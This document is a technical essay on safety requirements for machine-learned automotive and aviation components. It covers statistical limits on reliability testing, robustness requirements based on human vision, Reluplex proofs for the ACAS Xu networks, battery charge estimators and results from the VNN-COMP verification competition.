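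In line with ISO/PAS 8800, Shahbeigi and Hawkins want developers to justify each link between requirements. The lane case documents every link and numbers its justifications, so its errors are easy to find. Most are mistakes in algebra or units that engineers could make with any component. The dependence between frames is different, because nobody can determine it by inspecting the network.

### Three hundred million hours without a failure

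Testers can measure accuracy, recall and precision in a few days, but inferring the car's failure rate from those figures involves doubtful steps. To avoid those steps, they could try testing the vehicle requirement directly, by driving the car until they are confident that it leaves its lane less than once in 100 million hours.

The best result such a test can give is no failure at all. If the car fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it gets through *T* hours without failing is e^(−λ*T*). For 95 percent confidence, the test has to be so long that a car exactly at the limit would have only a 5 percent chance of passing:

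$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

For λ = 10⁻⁸ this gives 300 million hours. A thousand cars driving day and night would need 34 years and would cover about 33 billion kilometres. For the perception requirement of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ they would need 73 years. A single failure during the test raises the factor from 3 to about 4.7. The developers would also have retrained the network many times in those years, and the test hours would have to be accumulated again for each new version.

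Such a test is finite and has a clear result, so the requirement is verifiable in the narrowest sense. But it can't be checked at a reasonable cost, which is the other practical limit on verifiability.

This difficulty long predates learned components. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked it out at NASA for conventional software. Software doesn't wear out, and a given input either always produces the right answer or always produces the wrong one. But inputs arrive unpredictably, so failures look random from outside and have a rate. Butler and Finelli's example is an aircraft system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. On average, the first failure would take more than a million years to appear with one unit on test, and 114 years with 10,000 units.

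They also convert hourly targets into failures per input. For the lane detector's 100 frames per second, 10⁻⁸ per hour corresponds to 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per frame, if every wrong frame counts as a failure of the car. The York requirement allows an error rate about four trillion times higher. The car can meet the hourly target at that rate only if the tracker smooths over isolated errors, which requires that errors not last long.

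Butler and Finelli examined the same kind of reasoning in redundant software, where several teams each write a version of the same program and a vote decides between the results. If each of three versions fails once in a million executions and they fail independently, two of them fail together about three times in 10¹² executions. At one execution per second, the system's probability of failure would be about 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the failures are not independent, the hourly probability could be up to about 1 percent.

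In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Multiplying the error rates of successive frames assumes independence, just as multiplying the failure rates of different versions does, but successive frames share nearly everything, including the network, the light and the road.

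Extrapolating from a short test doesn't help. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who concluded that the versions were independent would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour when the true rate is 10⁻⁵. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute a model of joint failures but can never confirm one at such low rates. By the same reasoning, a week of driving could show that the figure of 1.05 is wrong, but a week without contrary evidence wouldn't show that it holds for runs of 143 frames.

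Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion from the other direction, by asking how strongly an observer should believe in a system after watching it work. For an observer with no prior opinion, they derive the probability that a system survives another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure:

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

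After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, and about a 1 in 100,000 chance of running another 100 million. Prior knowledge helps less than engineers hope. If a development method has succeeded on all of ten earlier products, the same approach gives a probability of 11/12 that it succeeds on the next, and a 1 in 12 chance of failure is high for a safety case. Mathematical proof can remove some doubts, but it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

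They don't conclude that such targets are meaningless. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour still means about a 10 percent chance of at least one failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The York target is similarly modest across a car fleet. If a million cars each used the function for an hour a day, the fleet would have three or four dangerous lane departures a year.

### Whether conventional software has to meet such a target

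Defenders of learned components can reasonably reply that ISO 26262 sets target failure rates for hardware but not for software. The 10⁻⁸ per hour figure is one of its targets for random hardware failures at ASIL D. For software, the standard relies on rigour instead, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes this as the established practice for safety-critical software in general. Rejecting a lane detector because nobody can test it for 300 million hours of driving would therefore hold it to a standard that no braking software has met by testing.

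The reply is right about ISO 26262, but less so about IEC 61508, the standard it was adapted from. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing of software, and highly recommends it for validating software in systems at its top integrity level, though it notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the exemption in principle, because they see no good reason to treat software differently if engineers treat a system's other risks quantitatively.

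A stronger objection is that conventional software can offer evidence of having no faults in place of a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of the debate, that good development practice is evidence that a program has no faults at all, but little evidence for any particular failure rate above zero. If a reviewer has good grounds to be 99 percent sure that the comparison in the repaired radar code is free of faults, then the chance that it ever causes an accident is at most 1 percent, however many hours the fleet drives. The reviewer can reach that confidence by reading a few lines of code, without a long test.

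Nobody can hold that belief about a network that may get 11 percent of its frames wrong. We know it has errors, so the only question is how often they matter, and the answer is a number. If we dropped that number because ISO 26262 doesn't require one for software, the lane detector would have neither the measured rate that hardware has nor the inspection that programmed software has.

The difference is smaller for large programs than for the radar code, because no reviewer can be 99 percent sure that a million lines are free of faults. Littlewood and Strigini call it astonishing that in 2011 users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what following its recommended practices shows about the finished system's dependability. So conventional software has an advantage in principle that its developers can't always use. A fair comparison would put a learned lane detector beside a complex programmed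 one and apply the same doubts to both top-level figures.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) supports treating the numbers for learned and programmed components alike. Its statistical methods mostly apply to both, with extra care for problems such as overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples too closely to handle new ones well. It also points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken the acceptable risk for the vehicle down into error rates for the AI component. It considers this assumption unmet for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. The York case shows how much work this breakdown takes.

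### Pairing a number with an argument

ISO/PAS 8800 responds to this problem by pairing a number with qualitative evidence. Its example is missing the same pedestrian twice in a row. Mickle and Nelson give the number as no double miss in 10⁸ hours of driving, and the qualitative evidence concerns the diversity of the pedestrians.

Under the zero-failure rule, verifying the original limit of one double miss per million hours takes only 3 million hours without a double miss. A test of 10⁸ hours would support a limit of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 33 times stricter. That test would take 1,000 cars more than 11 years, compared with about four months for 3 million hours. The larger figure may be a margin for the differences between test drives and real traffic, but it makes the requirement harder, rather than easier, to verify.

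The qualitative half is needed because the zero-failure rule assumes that the test hours resemble the hours in service, and more hours alone can't ensure that. Three million hours on the same sunny motorway would satisfy the rule without testing anything involving children, wheelchairs or rain. For the lane detector, the equivalent would be a list of situations that cause long bursts of errors, such as low sun on wet asphalt or temporary lines at roadworks, with a minimum number of separate places for each. The places need to be separate because a hundred frames of one bridge shadow count as a single sample, while shadows from a hundred bridges count as close to a hundred. Such requirements can be checked and directly address the dependence between frames, but they can't reveal a situation that nobody thought to list.

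Simulation makes the hours easier to accumulate. The 3 × 10⁸ hours for the lane detector contain about 10¹⁴ frames, which 1,000 processors could process in about four months if each handled 10,000 frames per second. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubts are whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks each result as right or wrong can be trusted. For a camera network, realism is harder to establish, as with the stop-sign detector's artificial rain.

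The remaining option is to combine a shorter test with other evidence. Suppose an assessor studies the car's design and is 90 percent sure that it meets the limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. A cautious calculation then assigns the other 10 percent to the least favourable failure rate that the test leaves plausible. After a million hours without a failure, that rate is about one in a million hours, because a car with that rate would have roughly a one-in-three chance of passing the test. The expected failure rate, averaged over both possibilities, is at most about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. This is a twentieth of the 10⁻⁶ that the calculation would give without the assessor's prior belief, but it is still five times the target.

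The 90 percent is also hard to justify. In the 2025 talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini warned that expensive analyses claiming accidents are as improbable as the rules require are often wrong. For a lane detector, the assessor's confidence would have to come largely from the design around the network: how long the tracker can bridge a gap, whether another sensor can check the camera's output, and how soon the car hands over or slows down. Engineers can specify and test each of these with ordinary methods. They would then need to show that the safeguards don't fail in the same low sun as the camera. This is the independence problem again, though with fewer and more visible causes to examine.

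## Image requirements measured against human vision

Salay and Czarnecki concluded that nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like, yet people recognise one at a glance. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu et al., 2022), which both later co-wrote, uses that ability directly. It proposes that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it must not affect the component's decision either.

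The rule doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian or a car. The Waterloo audit's invariant for added snow set no limit on the amount, whereas this rule takes its limit from an experiment with people.

### Measuring the change in a picture

Hu and colleagues started with 50 image transformations from two software collections. To select those that matter for safety, they used CV-HAZOP, a checklist of what can go wrong in computer vision, from the light source to the camera. Defocus blur, for example, matches an entry about the camera's focus. They kept one transformation per checklist entry and dropped those whose strength can't vary continuously. Eight remained: frost, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and two changes of colour.

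The software's own settings are a poor measure of how much a picture has changed. The same brightness setting can reveal a car in a dark picture and wash it out in a bright one. The requirements therefore use a measure of visible change, Δv, between an original image *x* and its altered version *x′*:

$$\Delta_v(x,x')=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the change is invisible or improves the image}\\ 1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

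Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an existing measure of how much of the original image's visual information remains. Hu, Marsso and colleagues' poster about the work shows a picture that looks unchanged at Δv = 0.005, is still recognisable at 0.71 and is unrecognisable at 0.96.

### Where people start to fail

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose between "car" and "not car". Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. For each transformation, five people judged each of 1,000 altered pictures, and others judged the originals, which produced 80,000 answers in all.

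Hu and colleagues then sorted the altered pictures by Δv and looked for the level at which people became significantly less accurate than they were on the originals. They used the same method to find a second limit, the level at which people's answers began to differ from those given for the originals.

| Transformation | Limit for correct answers | Limit for unchanged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
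| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

These limits apply to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, both frost limits are 0.61. The limits seem stable within one collection, since random subsets of 60 percent of the pictures gave nearly the same curves. A carmaker would still have to repeat the experiment with pictures from its own camera. That need not take long, because 5,000 glances of 0.2 seconds total 1,000 seconds of viewing per transformation.

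For brightness, the paper contradicts itself. Its text gives limits of 0.80 and 0.86, but its table has 0.87 for both.

### Two requirements for frost

The first class of requirement is correctness preservation. For frost, the component must recognise cars at least as accurately in pictures with a Δv of up to 0.84 as in the originals. The second class, prediction preservation, compares the component's answers with its own earlier answers. Over frost with a Δv of up to 0.91, the component must keep its answer at least as often as it does when the frost is barely visible. If *m* is accuracy, *s* is the share of unchanged answers and ε is a very small change, the two requirements are:

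$$m(\Delta_v\le 0.84)\ \ge\ m(\text{originals})\qquad\qquad s(\Delta_v\le 0.91)\ \ge\ s(\Delta_v\le\varepsilon)$$

Testers can check prediction preservation on unlabelled road images. But if it were the only requirement, a component could pass while keeping its wrong answers and changing some right ones, as Hu and colleagues point out on their poster. If correctness preservation were the only requirement, a component could pass by being right equally often but about different images.

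A program can run the whole check. It draws batches of images, adds random amounts of frost within the limit, runs the component and calculates the average loss of accuracy, Δm, and its standard deviation, σ. The component passes if

$$\Delta m + 1.645\,\sigma \le 0$$

which is meant to give 95 percent confidence that accuracy has not dropped. For Gaussian noise, the widely used classifier ResNet50 lost 0.0045 with a σ of 0.0061. The sum is 0.0145, so it failed.

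### Why no classifier passed

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none satisfied a requirement with 95 percent confidence. They don't find this surprising, because nobody had trained the classifiers on the full range of changes that people tolerate.

The test is also partly responsible. With that σ, ResNet50 would have needed to be 1.0 percentage point more accurate on noisy pictures than on clean ones, which was impossible because its accuracy on clean pictures was already 99.53 percent. Larger batches would reduce σ, but a component that is equally accurate on noisy and clean pictures would still pass at most about one time in twenty. The requirement therefore has a feasibility problem, because a component can reliably meet it only by being more accurate on noisy pictures than on clean ones.

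People are judged more leniently, because their limit is the point where a drop in accuracy becomes statistically detectable. If people are right about 95 percent of clean pictures and the researchers compare groups of 250 answers, accuracy has to fall by more than 2 percentage points before the drop counts. More participants would make smaller drops detectable, which would lower the limit and make the component's requirement easier to meet. It makes little sense for a safety requirement to depend on the size of the experiment.

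A stated tolerance, such as a loss of 1 percentage point for both people and components, would solve both problems. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that matching people may seem too hard, but they keep the requirement so that the comparison is fair, and they suggest that better training data might let components meet it.

Each requirement compares a component only with itself, so a useless component can meet it. As with the Waterloo invariants, a component that always gives the same answer would pass the check on prediction preservation, which all 13 real classifiers failed. It also satisfies the definition of correctness preservation, since frost doesn't reduce its accuracy. Both classes therefore need a separate requirement on how well the component recognises cars in clean pictures.

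The method revealed weaknesses that CIFAR-10-C, a standard robustness benchmark, had understated. The benchmark applies each transformation at five preset strengths. A classifier called RLAT correctly classified 98.75 percent of the benchmark's frost images, but only 94.14 percent over the range of frost that people tolerate. Its error rate over that range was nearly five times its error rate on the benchmark.

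Hu and colleagues emphasise a different result, for JPEG compression, where one classifier ranked second of seven on both the benchmark and correctness preservation but last on prediction preservation. The JPEG figures need checking, though, because the paper reports that only 2.27 percent of RLAT's answers changed. RLAT's accuracy fell from 99.27 to 94.43 percent in the same comparison, so at least 4.84 percent of its answers must have changed.

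### The requirement against the ISO 26262 criteria

The frost requirement is well worded apart from the missing tolerance. Its procedure is finite and ends in a pass or a fail, and each requirement covers one transformation and one property. Testers still have to choose the number of batches and the number of images in each. Hu and colleagues advise them to check that two runs with different random seeds give similar estimates, but σ depends on the batch size, so two laboratories could reach different verdicts on the same component. A complete requirement would specify the number of batches and their size.

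The requirement also states a range of inputs, which "moderate camera noise" did not do for the motorway detector. The evidence for that range is still only a sample of pictures. The method tests one transformation at a time, so a network could pass the tests for frost and low light but fail when the two occur together. None of the eight transformations adds fog or glare, and Δv doesn't work for changes of shape or viewpoint. Hawkins's haze test included fog but had no limit based on what people can see.

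Averaging causes another gap. The paper's title implies that the system will see whatever a person can see, but the formulas compare averages over thousands of pictures. A stricter version could treat each picture that all five participants recognised but the component missed as a failure to investigate. The experiment already provides the data for this check, which would be closer to how ISO 26262 treats a failed unit test.

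Traceability is the weakest point. CV-HAZOP links frost to a possible fault in a camera image, and the group's poster describes how to match a hazardous situation, such as frost on the windscreen, with a transformation that simulates it. This gives the requirement a source, as ISO/PAS 8800 requires. But the figure of 0.84 comes from people looking at photographs on a website, and nothing connects it with a car's speed, its distance from an obstacle or the acceptable number of missed cars.

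*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies the ISO 26262 hazard analysis to perception networks. One hazard it identifies is a collision caused by the network failing to detect an object in unfamiliar conditions. The safety goal is reliable detection in diverse and previously unseen scenarios. Unlike the frost requirement, this goal is linked to harm, but a tester couldn't pass or fail a network on it until someone derived a figure like 0.84 from it.

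### People as the yardstick

The participants had only 200 milliseconds per picture. Researchers use this limit to make the comparison with a network fairer, because it leaves the brain little time to process the image further. A driver can look at an unclear shape for a second or two and watch it move, so the experiment may underestimate what a driver would recognise and make the requirement too easy to meet.

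Drivers also have accidents because they can't see. The rule sets no requirement for the component in fog too thick for people to see through, so a car that is equally blind would comply. Hu and colleagues regard human performance as a minimum, and they argue that nobody can require a component to withstand arbitrary changes. That is reasonable for a camera alone, but a car may also have radar, and a sensible driver slows down in fog, so the vehicle needs its own requirements for radar and speed. Jesse Cummings, a researcher quoted by The Decoder, wants a higher target, with models able to recognise any image, perhaps especially those that people find hard.

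Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, repeated the experiment with 7,718 participants, 14 transformations and 16 object categories. With Gaussian noise, the three best of 21 networks were more accurate than people once visible change (Δv) exceeded 0.85. But over the full range of visible change, no network matched human accuracy, and the gap was largest for blur.

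*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for networks. It compares 58 vision models with 19 people on six new distortions that were unlikely to appear in training data, such as breaking a photograph into mosaic tiles or covering it with stickers. The people were tested in a laboratory and had 2.5 seconds per image. The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, though people still did better on the strongest version of a distortion that rebuilds the picture from bent vertical lines. The 2022 results are therefore a poor guide to what current networks can do. But the comparison takes the best model for each distortion separately, whereas a car has to use the same network in all conditions.

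A requirement based on average accuracy can't distinguish between a person and a network that are equally accurate but fail on different images. Li and colleagues measured this difference using error consistency, κ, which is 1 if two observers fail on exactly the same images and 0 if their failures coincide only as often as expected by chance. Between people and models, κ ranged from 0 to 0.4. If a person and a network each recognise 950 of 1,000 pictures, the network misses about 47 pictures that the person recognises at κ = 0, and about 28 at κ = 0.4.

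Such mistakes are dangerous partly because people don't expect them. Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs* that people misunderstand the weaknesses of computer vision and tend to trust it too much. A driver supervising the car may therefore not be ready to intervene when it misses something obvious.

Cameras and networks also respond to differences that people can't see. Shen and colleagues found that four types of image noise affected people in much the same way, but that networks performed better under heavy uniform noise than under heavy Gaussian noise. Testers can therefore use the same human limit for all four types but have to test the network on each. Deliberate attacks are harder to cover. Pavlitska and colleagues describe a sticker on a vehicle that makes a network detect an empty road. The sticker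 doesn't hide the vehicle from a person, so the rule clearly forbids that error, but a test with random noise and frost is unlikely to find it.

### From classifiers to detectors

Shen and colleagues also repaired some of the flaws in the 2022 requirements. Instead of comparing a network with itself, they plot its accuracy and people's accuracy against Δv and calculate how far the network falls short:

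$$\mathrm{HMRI}=1-\frac{\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\;h(v)-n(v)\big)\,dv}{\int_0^1 h(v)\,dv}$$

Here *h*(*v*) is human accuracy at a visible change of *v*, and *n*(*v*) is the network's. A score of 1 means the network is at least as accurate as the average person at every level of visible change, so strong results in light frost can't compensate for failures in heavy frost. A component that always gives the same answer would now score badly.

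They also tested the earlier suggestion about training data. Retraining a standard network on about 12,000 images raised its score for frost from 0.52 to 0.69 and for glass blur from 0.57 to 0.77. Better data evidently helps, but it left a considerable gap.

A classifier only has to name what is in a picture, whereas a car also needs to know where it is. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extend the method to object detection by splitting the task into locating an object and classifying what has been located. The precision of the whole is the product of the two parts:

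$$\text{Precision}_{\text{detection}}=\text{Precision}_{\text{location}}\times\text{Precision}_{\text{class, given location}}$$

They prove that a detector which satisfies the requirement on each part also satisfies the requirement on detection. Hawkins's stop-sign example needed a link of this kind between its average precision and the requirements above it. The converse doesn't hold, because overall precision can rise while one part gets worse. If frost reduces the first factor from 0.90 to 0.85 but raises the second from 0.80 to 0.85, overall precision rises from 0.72 to 0.7225. Missed pedestrians don't affect precision, so an argument about failing to brake would need a similar result for recall.

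Splitting the task also helps developers choose between detectors. Two detectors had the same average precision in detecting people, 0.39, but one met the location requirement to a degree of 0.77 and the classification requirement to 0.84, while the other scored 0.81 and 0.73. The human data are still limited, since *Human Experiment*, a page that accompanies the paper, covers only frost and brightness.

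The detector tests used PASCAL VOC, a general collection of photographs. For driving scenes, *Humans vs. AI in Detecting Vehicles and Humans in Driving Scenarios* reports that a small detector, YOLOv5s, matched human experts at finding vehicles, even in difficult cases such as partly hidden ones. This result compares performance on a set of scenes, and would need limits on visible change to become a requirement like the one for frost.

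The Toronto group has since moved from single requirements to the safety case. *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (2025) extends AMLAS, the York method behind the stop-sign example, with an argument about changes such as frost and dimmer light. The argument requires performance to remain "reasonably unaffected". This wording allows some loss, since requiring none would be impossible to meet, but a tester can't apply it until somebody decides how much loss is reasonable.

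*Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) offers a measure that could help with that decision. It is the farthest distance at which a system reliably detects an object, allowing for variation in the system's outputs. Engineers can compare this distance directly with the car's stopping distance, which they can't do with a Δv of 0.84. An experiment could measure the same distance for human drivers in the same fog.

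## Learned components small enough to prove

Some learned components take in a few numbers, such as a distance and two speeds, and don't have to recognise pedestrians or cars. Engineers can calculate or measure the right answer for these components. A program can sometimes prove that such a component meets a requirement for every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody has tested.

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes replacing the table with 45 small neural networks trained to reproduce it, which together take up less than 3 megabytes.

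Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The system chooses among 45 networks based on the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which the developers divided into nine steps. The chosen network scores "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns in each direction, and the system issues the advice with the lowest score.

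### One requirement as a formula

Katz and colleagues checked ten requirements on these networks. Under the third, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft:

$$1500\le\rho\le1800,\;\;|\theta|\le0.06,\;\;\psi\ge3.10,\;\;v_{\text{own}}\ge980,\;\;v_{\text{int}}\ge960\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;s_{\text{clear}}>\min(s_1,s_2,s_3,s_4)$$

Here ρ is the distance to the intruder in feet, θ is the intruder's direction, and ψ is its heading relative to the aircraft's own, with both angles in radians. The speeds are in feet per second, and *s*₁ to *s*₄ are the scores of the four turns. A ψ of about 3.14 means the two aircraft are flying in opposite directions.

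This is worded as well as the radar requirement. Every term is a number the system already has, so nobody needs to decide what an intruder looks like.

The requirement is less convincing as protection against a collision. At these speeds the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second apart. Even if one of them immediately began a strong turn of 3 degrees per second, it would move only about 7 metres sideways before they met. Good advice has to come much earlier, at distances the requirement doesn't cover. It covers only about one part in 40 million of the network's input space by volume.

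### Splitting neurons into two cases

Each neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's graph therefore bends at zero. If a solver assumes which side of the bend every neuron is on, the whole network becomes a set of linear equations, and standard methods can determine whether any input violates the requirement.

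Two neurons are enough to show the procedure. Suppose a network has one input *x* and computes

$$n_1=\max(0,x),\qquad n_2=\max(0,-x),\qquad y=n_1+n_2$$

The requirement is that *y* does not exceed 1 for any *x* between −1 and 1. The solver searches each of four cases for an input with *y* > 1.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Possible inputs | Output | Can *y* exceed 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ *x* ≤ 1 | *y* = *x* | no |
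| inactive | active | −1 ≤ *x* ≤ 0 | *y* = −*x* | no |
| active | active | *x* = 0 | *y* = 0 | no |
| inactive | inactive | *x* = 0 | *y* = 0 | no |

The cases cover every input, so the requirement holds for infinitely many values of *x*. If the limit were 0.8, the first case would yield a counterexample such as *x* = 0.9. Katz and colleagues use the same two neurons in their example. Their equations produce the input's absolute value, so the output equals the input only when the input isn't negative, although they describe the two as always identical.

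With 300 neurons there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check individually. But one split often settles other neurons too. In the example, if *x* is positive, −*x* must be negative, so the second neuron has only one possible case. Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, splits a neuron only when it can't make progress otherwise. They found that splitting about 10 percent of the neurons often fixed the rest. They also prove that the problem is NP-complete, so in the worst case a solver's running time may grow exponentially with the size of the network.

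A reviewer of the radar code generalized the results of five tests to all other inputs by reading one comparison. Nobody can do this by reading a network of 300 neurons, but the solver's case analysis provides the same kind of assurance.

### What Reluplex proved

| Requirement | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower intruder, the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
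| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| 3. No "clear of conflict" for an intruder approaching head-on | 42 | all proved |
| 4. No "clear of conflict" for a slower intruder ahead, moving away | 42 | all proved |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The network gives one specified piece of advice in one region | 1 each | all proved |
| 7. No strong turn when the separation in height is large | 1 | timed out |
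| 8. With large separation in height and previous advice "weak left", the network advises "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated |

A solver can establish only that a network violates a requirement, not which of them is wrong. Katz and colleagues found that the counterexample to requirement 8 was a real error, because the network did not match the lookup table there. Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Katz and colleagues decided that the behaviour that violated requirement 2 was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. That may be right, but then the requirement was wrong, and under ISO 26262 somebody would have to correct it and record why.

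Requirement 7 covers the entire input space of its network, and Reluplex couldn't settle it. Solvers have since become much faster. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three solvers settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. The Reluplex runs that finished took about ten days of computing in total.

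### A battery estimator without an error limit

Cars contain similarly small learned components. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) examines one that estimates a battery's state of charge, the percentage of its capacity that remains. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

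The group, from the Swedish research institute RISE, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the learned estimator and ISO 26262 to a programmed monitor beside it. The monitor checks voltage and temperature and can block a dangerous estimate. The group considers ISO 21448 unnecessary because the system has no complex sensors such as cameras.

For requirements, Skoglund and colleagues treat the estimator as a sensor and start from the sensor failures listed in Part 5 of ISO 26262. A sensor's signal can leave its valid range, have a constant offset, oscillate, or get stuck at a plausible value. They assign some of these failures to the monitor and derive three tasks for the learned part:

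1. Detect stuck or oscillating signals during operation.
2. Compare the estimator's output with the expected output for known test patterns.
3. Respond properly to sensor readings outside the valid range.

They set no maximum error for the estimate of battery charge, so a tester couldn't pass or fail the component. This is surprising because a limit would be easier to state here than for almost any other learned component. Battery charge, unlike the category "pedestrian", is a quantity that a laboratory can measure.

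The tests address part of the second task. The researchers used an existing network that estimates the charge from 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature. They fixed one bit in one type of reading at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle, then compared the network's estimates with those it made from undisturbed data. They tested both values for 62 of the 64 bits in each type of reading, a total of 372 combinations.

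Faults in the voltage readings caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. The worst faults affected the bits that determine a number's order of magnitude. The software scales all readings to values between 0 and 1, and such a fault can turn a voltage of 0.8 into 1.6, which a programmed range check would catch. Other faults reduce a reading almost to zero, which could make the battery look nearly empty. Because that value is still within the range, catching these faults requires comparing the reading with another measurement.

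Skoglund and colleagues left testing the monitor to future work. The monitor relies on voltage, the input whose faults did the most damage. If it shares a voltage sensor with the estimator, a stuck reading could cause errors in both. The data also came only from discharging, although overcharging happens while the battery charges. The researchers believe their results illustrate charging as well, but only a test could confirm that.

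They describe several remaining difficulties. The monitor must handle every way the estimator can fail, or some safety requirements stay with the estimator. Training data can become outdated, so the car has to keep checking whether the data still matches actual conditions. The network's internal weighting is also opaque. Some temperature faults distorted the data more than any other fault but changed the estimates least, so engineers can't predict a fault's effect from its size. They add that, for most AI systems, formal methods can't determine whether the model meets its safety requirements.

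### A proof with an error limit

Formal methods work on at least one battery estimator. In *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023) trained a network on data from the same collection. The network takes voltage, current, temperature, average voltage and average current as inputs. They required its estimate to stay within 5 percent of the true charge despite sensor noise.

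The method calculates a range that is certain to contain every output the network could produce from the noisy inputs. If that range lies within the permitted limits, the requirement holds. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because the range can include values the network never produces.

The proof succeeded at each of 100 consecutive time steps with noise of up to 1 percent on all five inputs, but failed at every step with 2.5 percent. With noise on only the third input, it still succeeded at 10 percent. The third input is temperature if the network receives the inputs in the order the paper lists them. Temperature was the least influential input in the RISE tests, so a fault in the voltage sensor could be much more serious.

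The limit needs clarification, because "within 5 percent" of a 20 percent charge could mean 19 to 21 percent or 15 to 25 percent. The proofs also apply only to small changes around recorded readings. But combining the two studies gives most of a usable requirement: "While the battery is charging, the estimate shall not be more than 5 percentage points below the true charge, for sensor errors of up to 1 percent." Battery engineers would still have to show that an error of 5 points can't lead to overheating, and car engineers would have to show that the sensors are accurate to 1 percent.

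### How far proof has come

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks. In 2025, seven solvers competed on 25 sets of problems. A solver settles a problem by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, first calculates rough bounds on what a network can output, then splits cases to tighten them. In the two-neuron example, a rough bound would be 2, because each neuron can reach 1. One split would reduce the bound to 1.

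| Networks | Parameters in each | Property | Settled by the winner | Of which proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice over ranges of five inputs | 186 of 186 | 139 |
| Estimators of the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Limits on the estimate, or an estimate that changes in the right direction | 62 of 62 | 39 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same answer after small changes to all pixels | 125 of 200 | 125 |
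| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same answer after changes to all pixels | 43 of 45 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same answer after small pixel changes | 129 of 200 | 100 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same answer after changes to one or more pixels | 18 of 18 | 17 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard its problems are to settle. The winner settled every problem for VGG16 but only 62.5 percent for vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The kind of network and the number of pixels that may change also matter. The winner's developers proposed the problems for the transformers and the CIFAR-100 classifiers and removed the easiest ones, so the winner would otherwise have settled a larger share of those problems.

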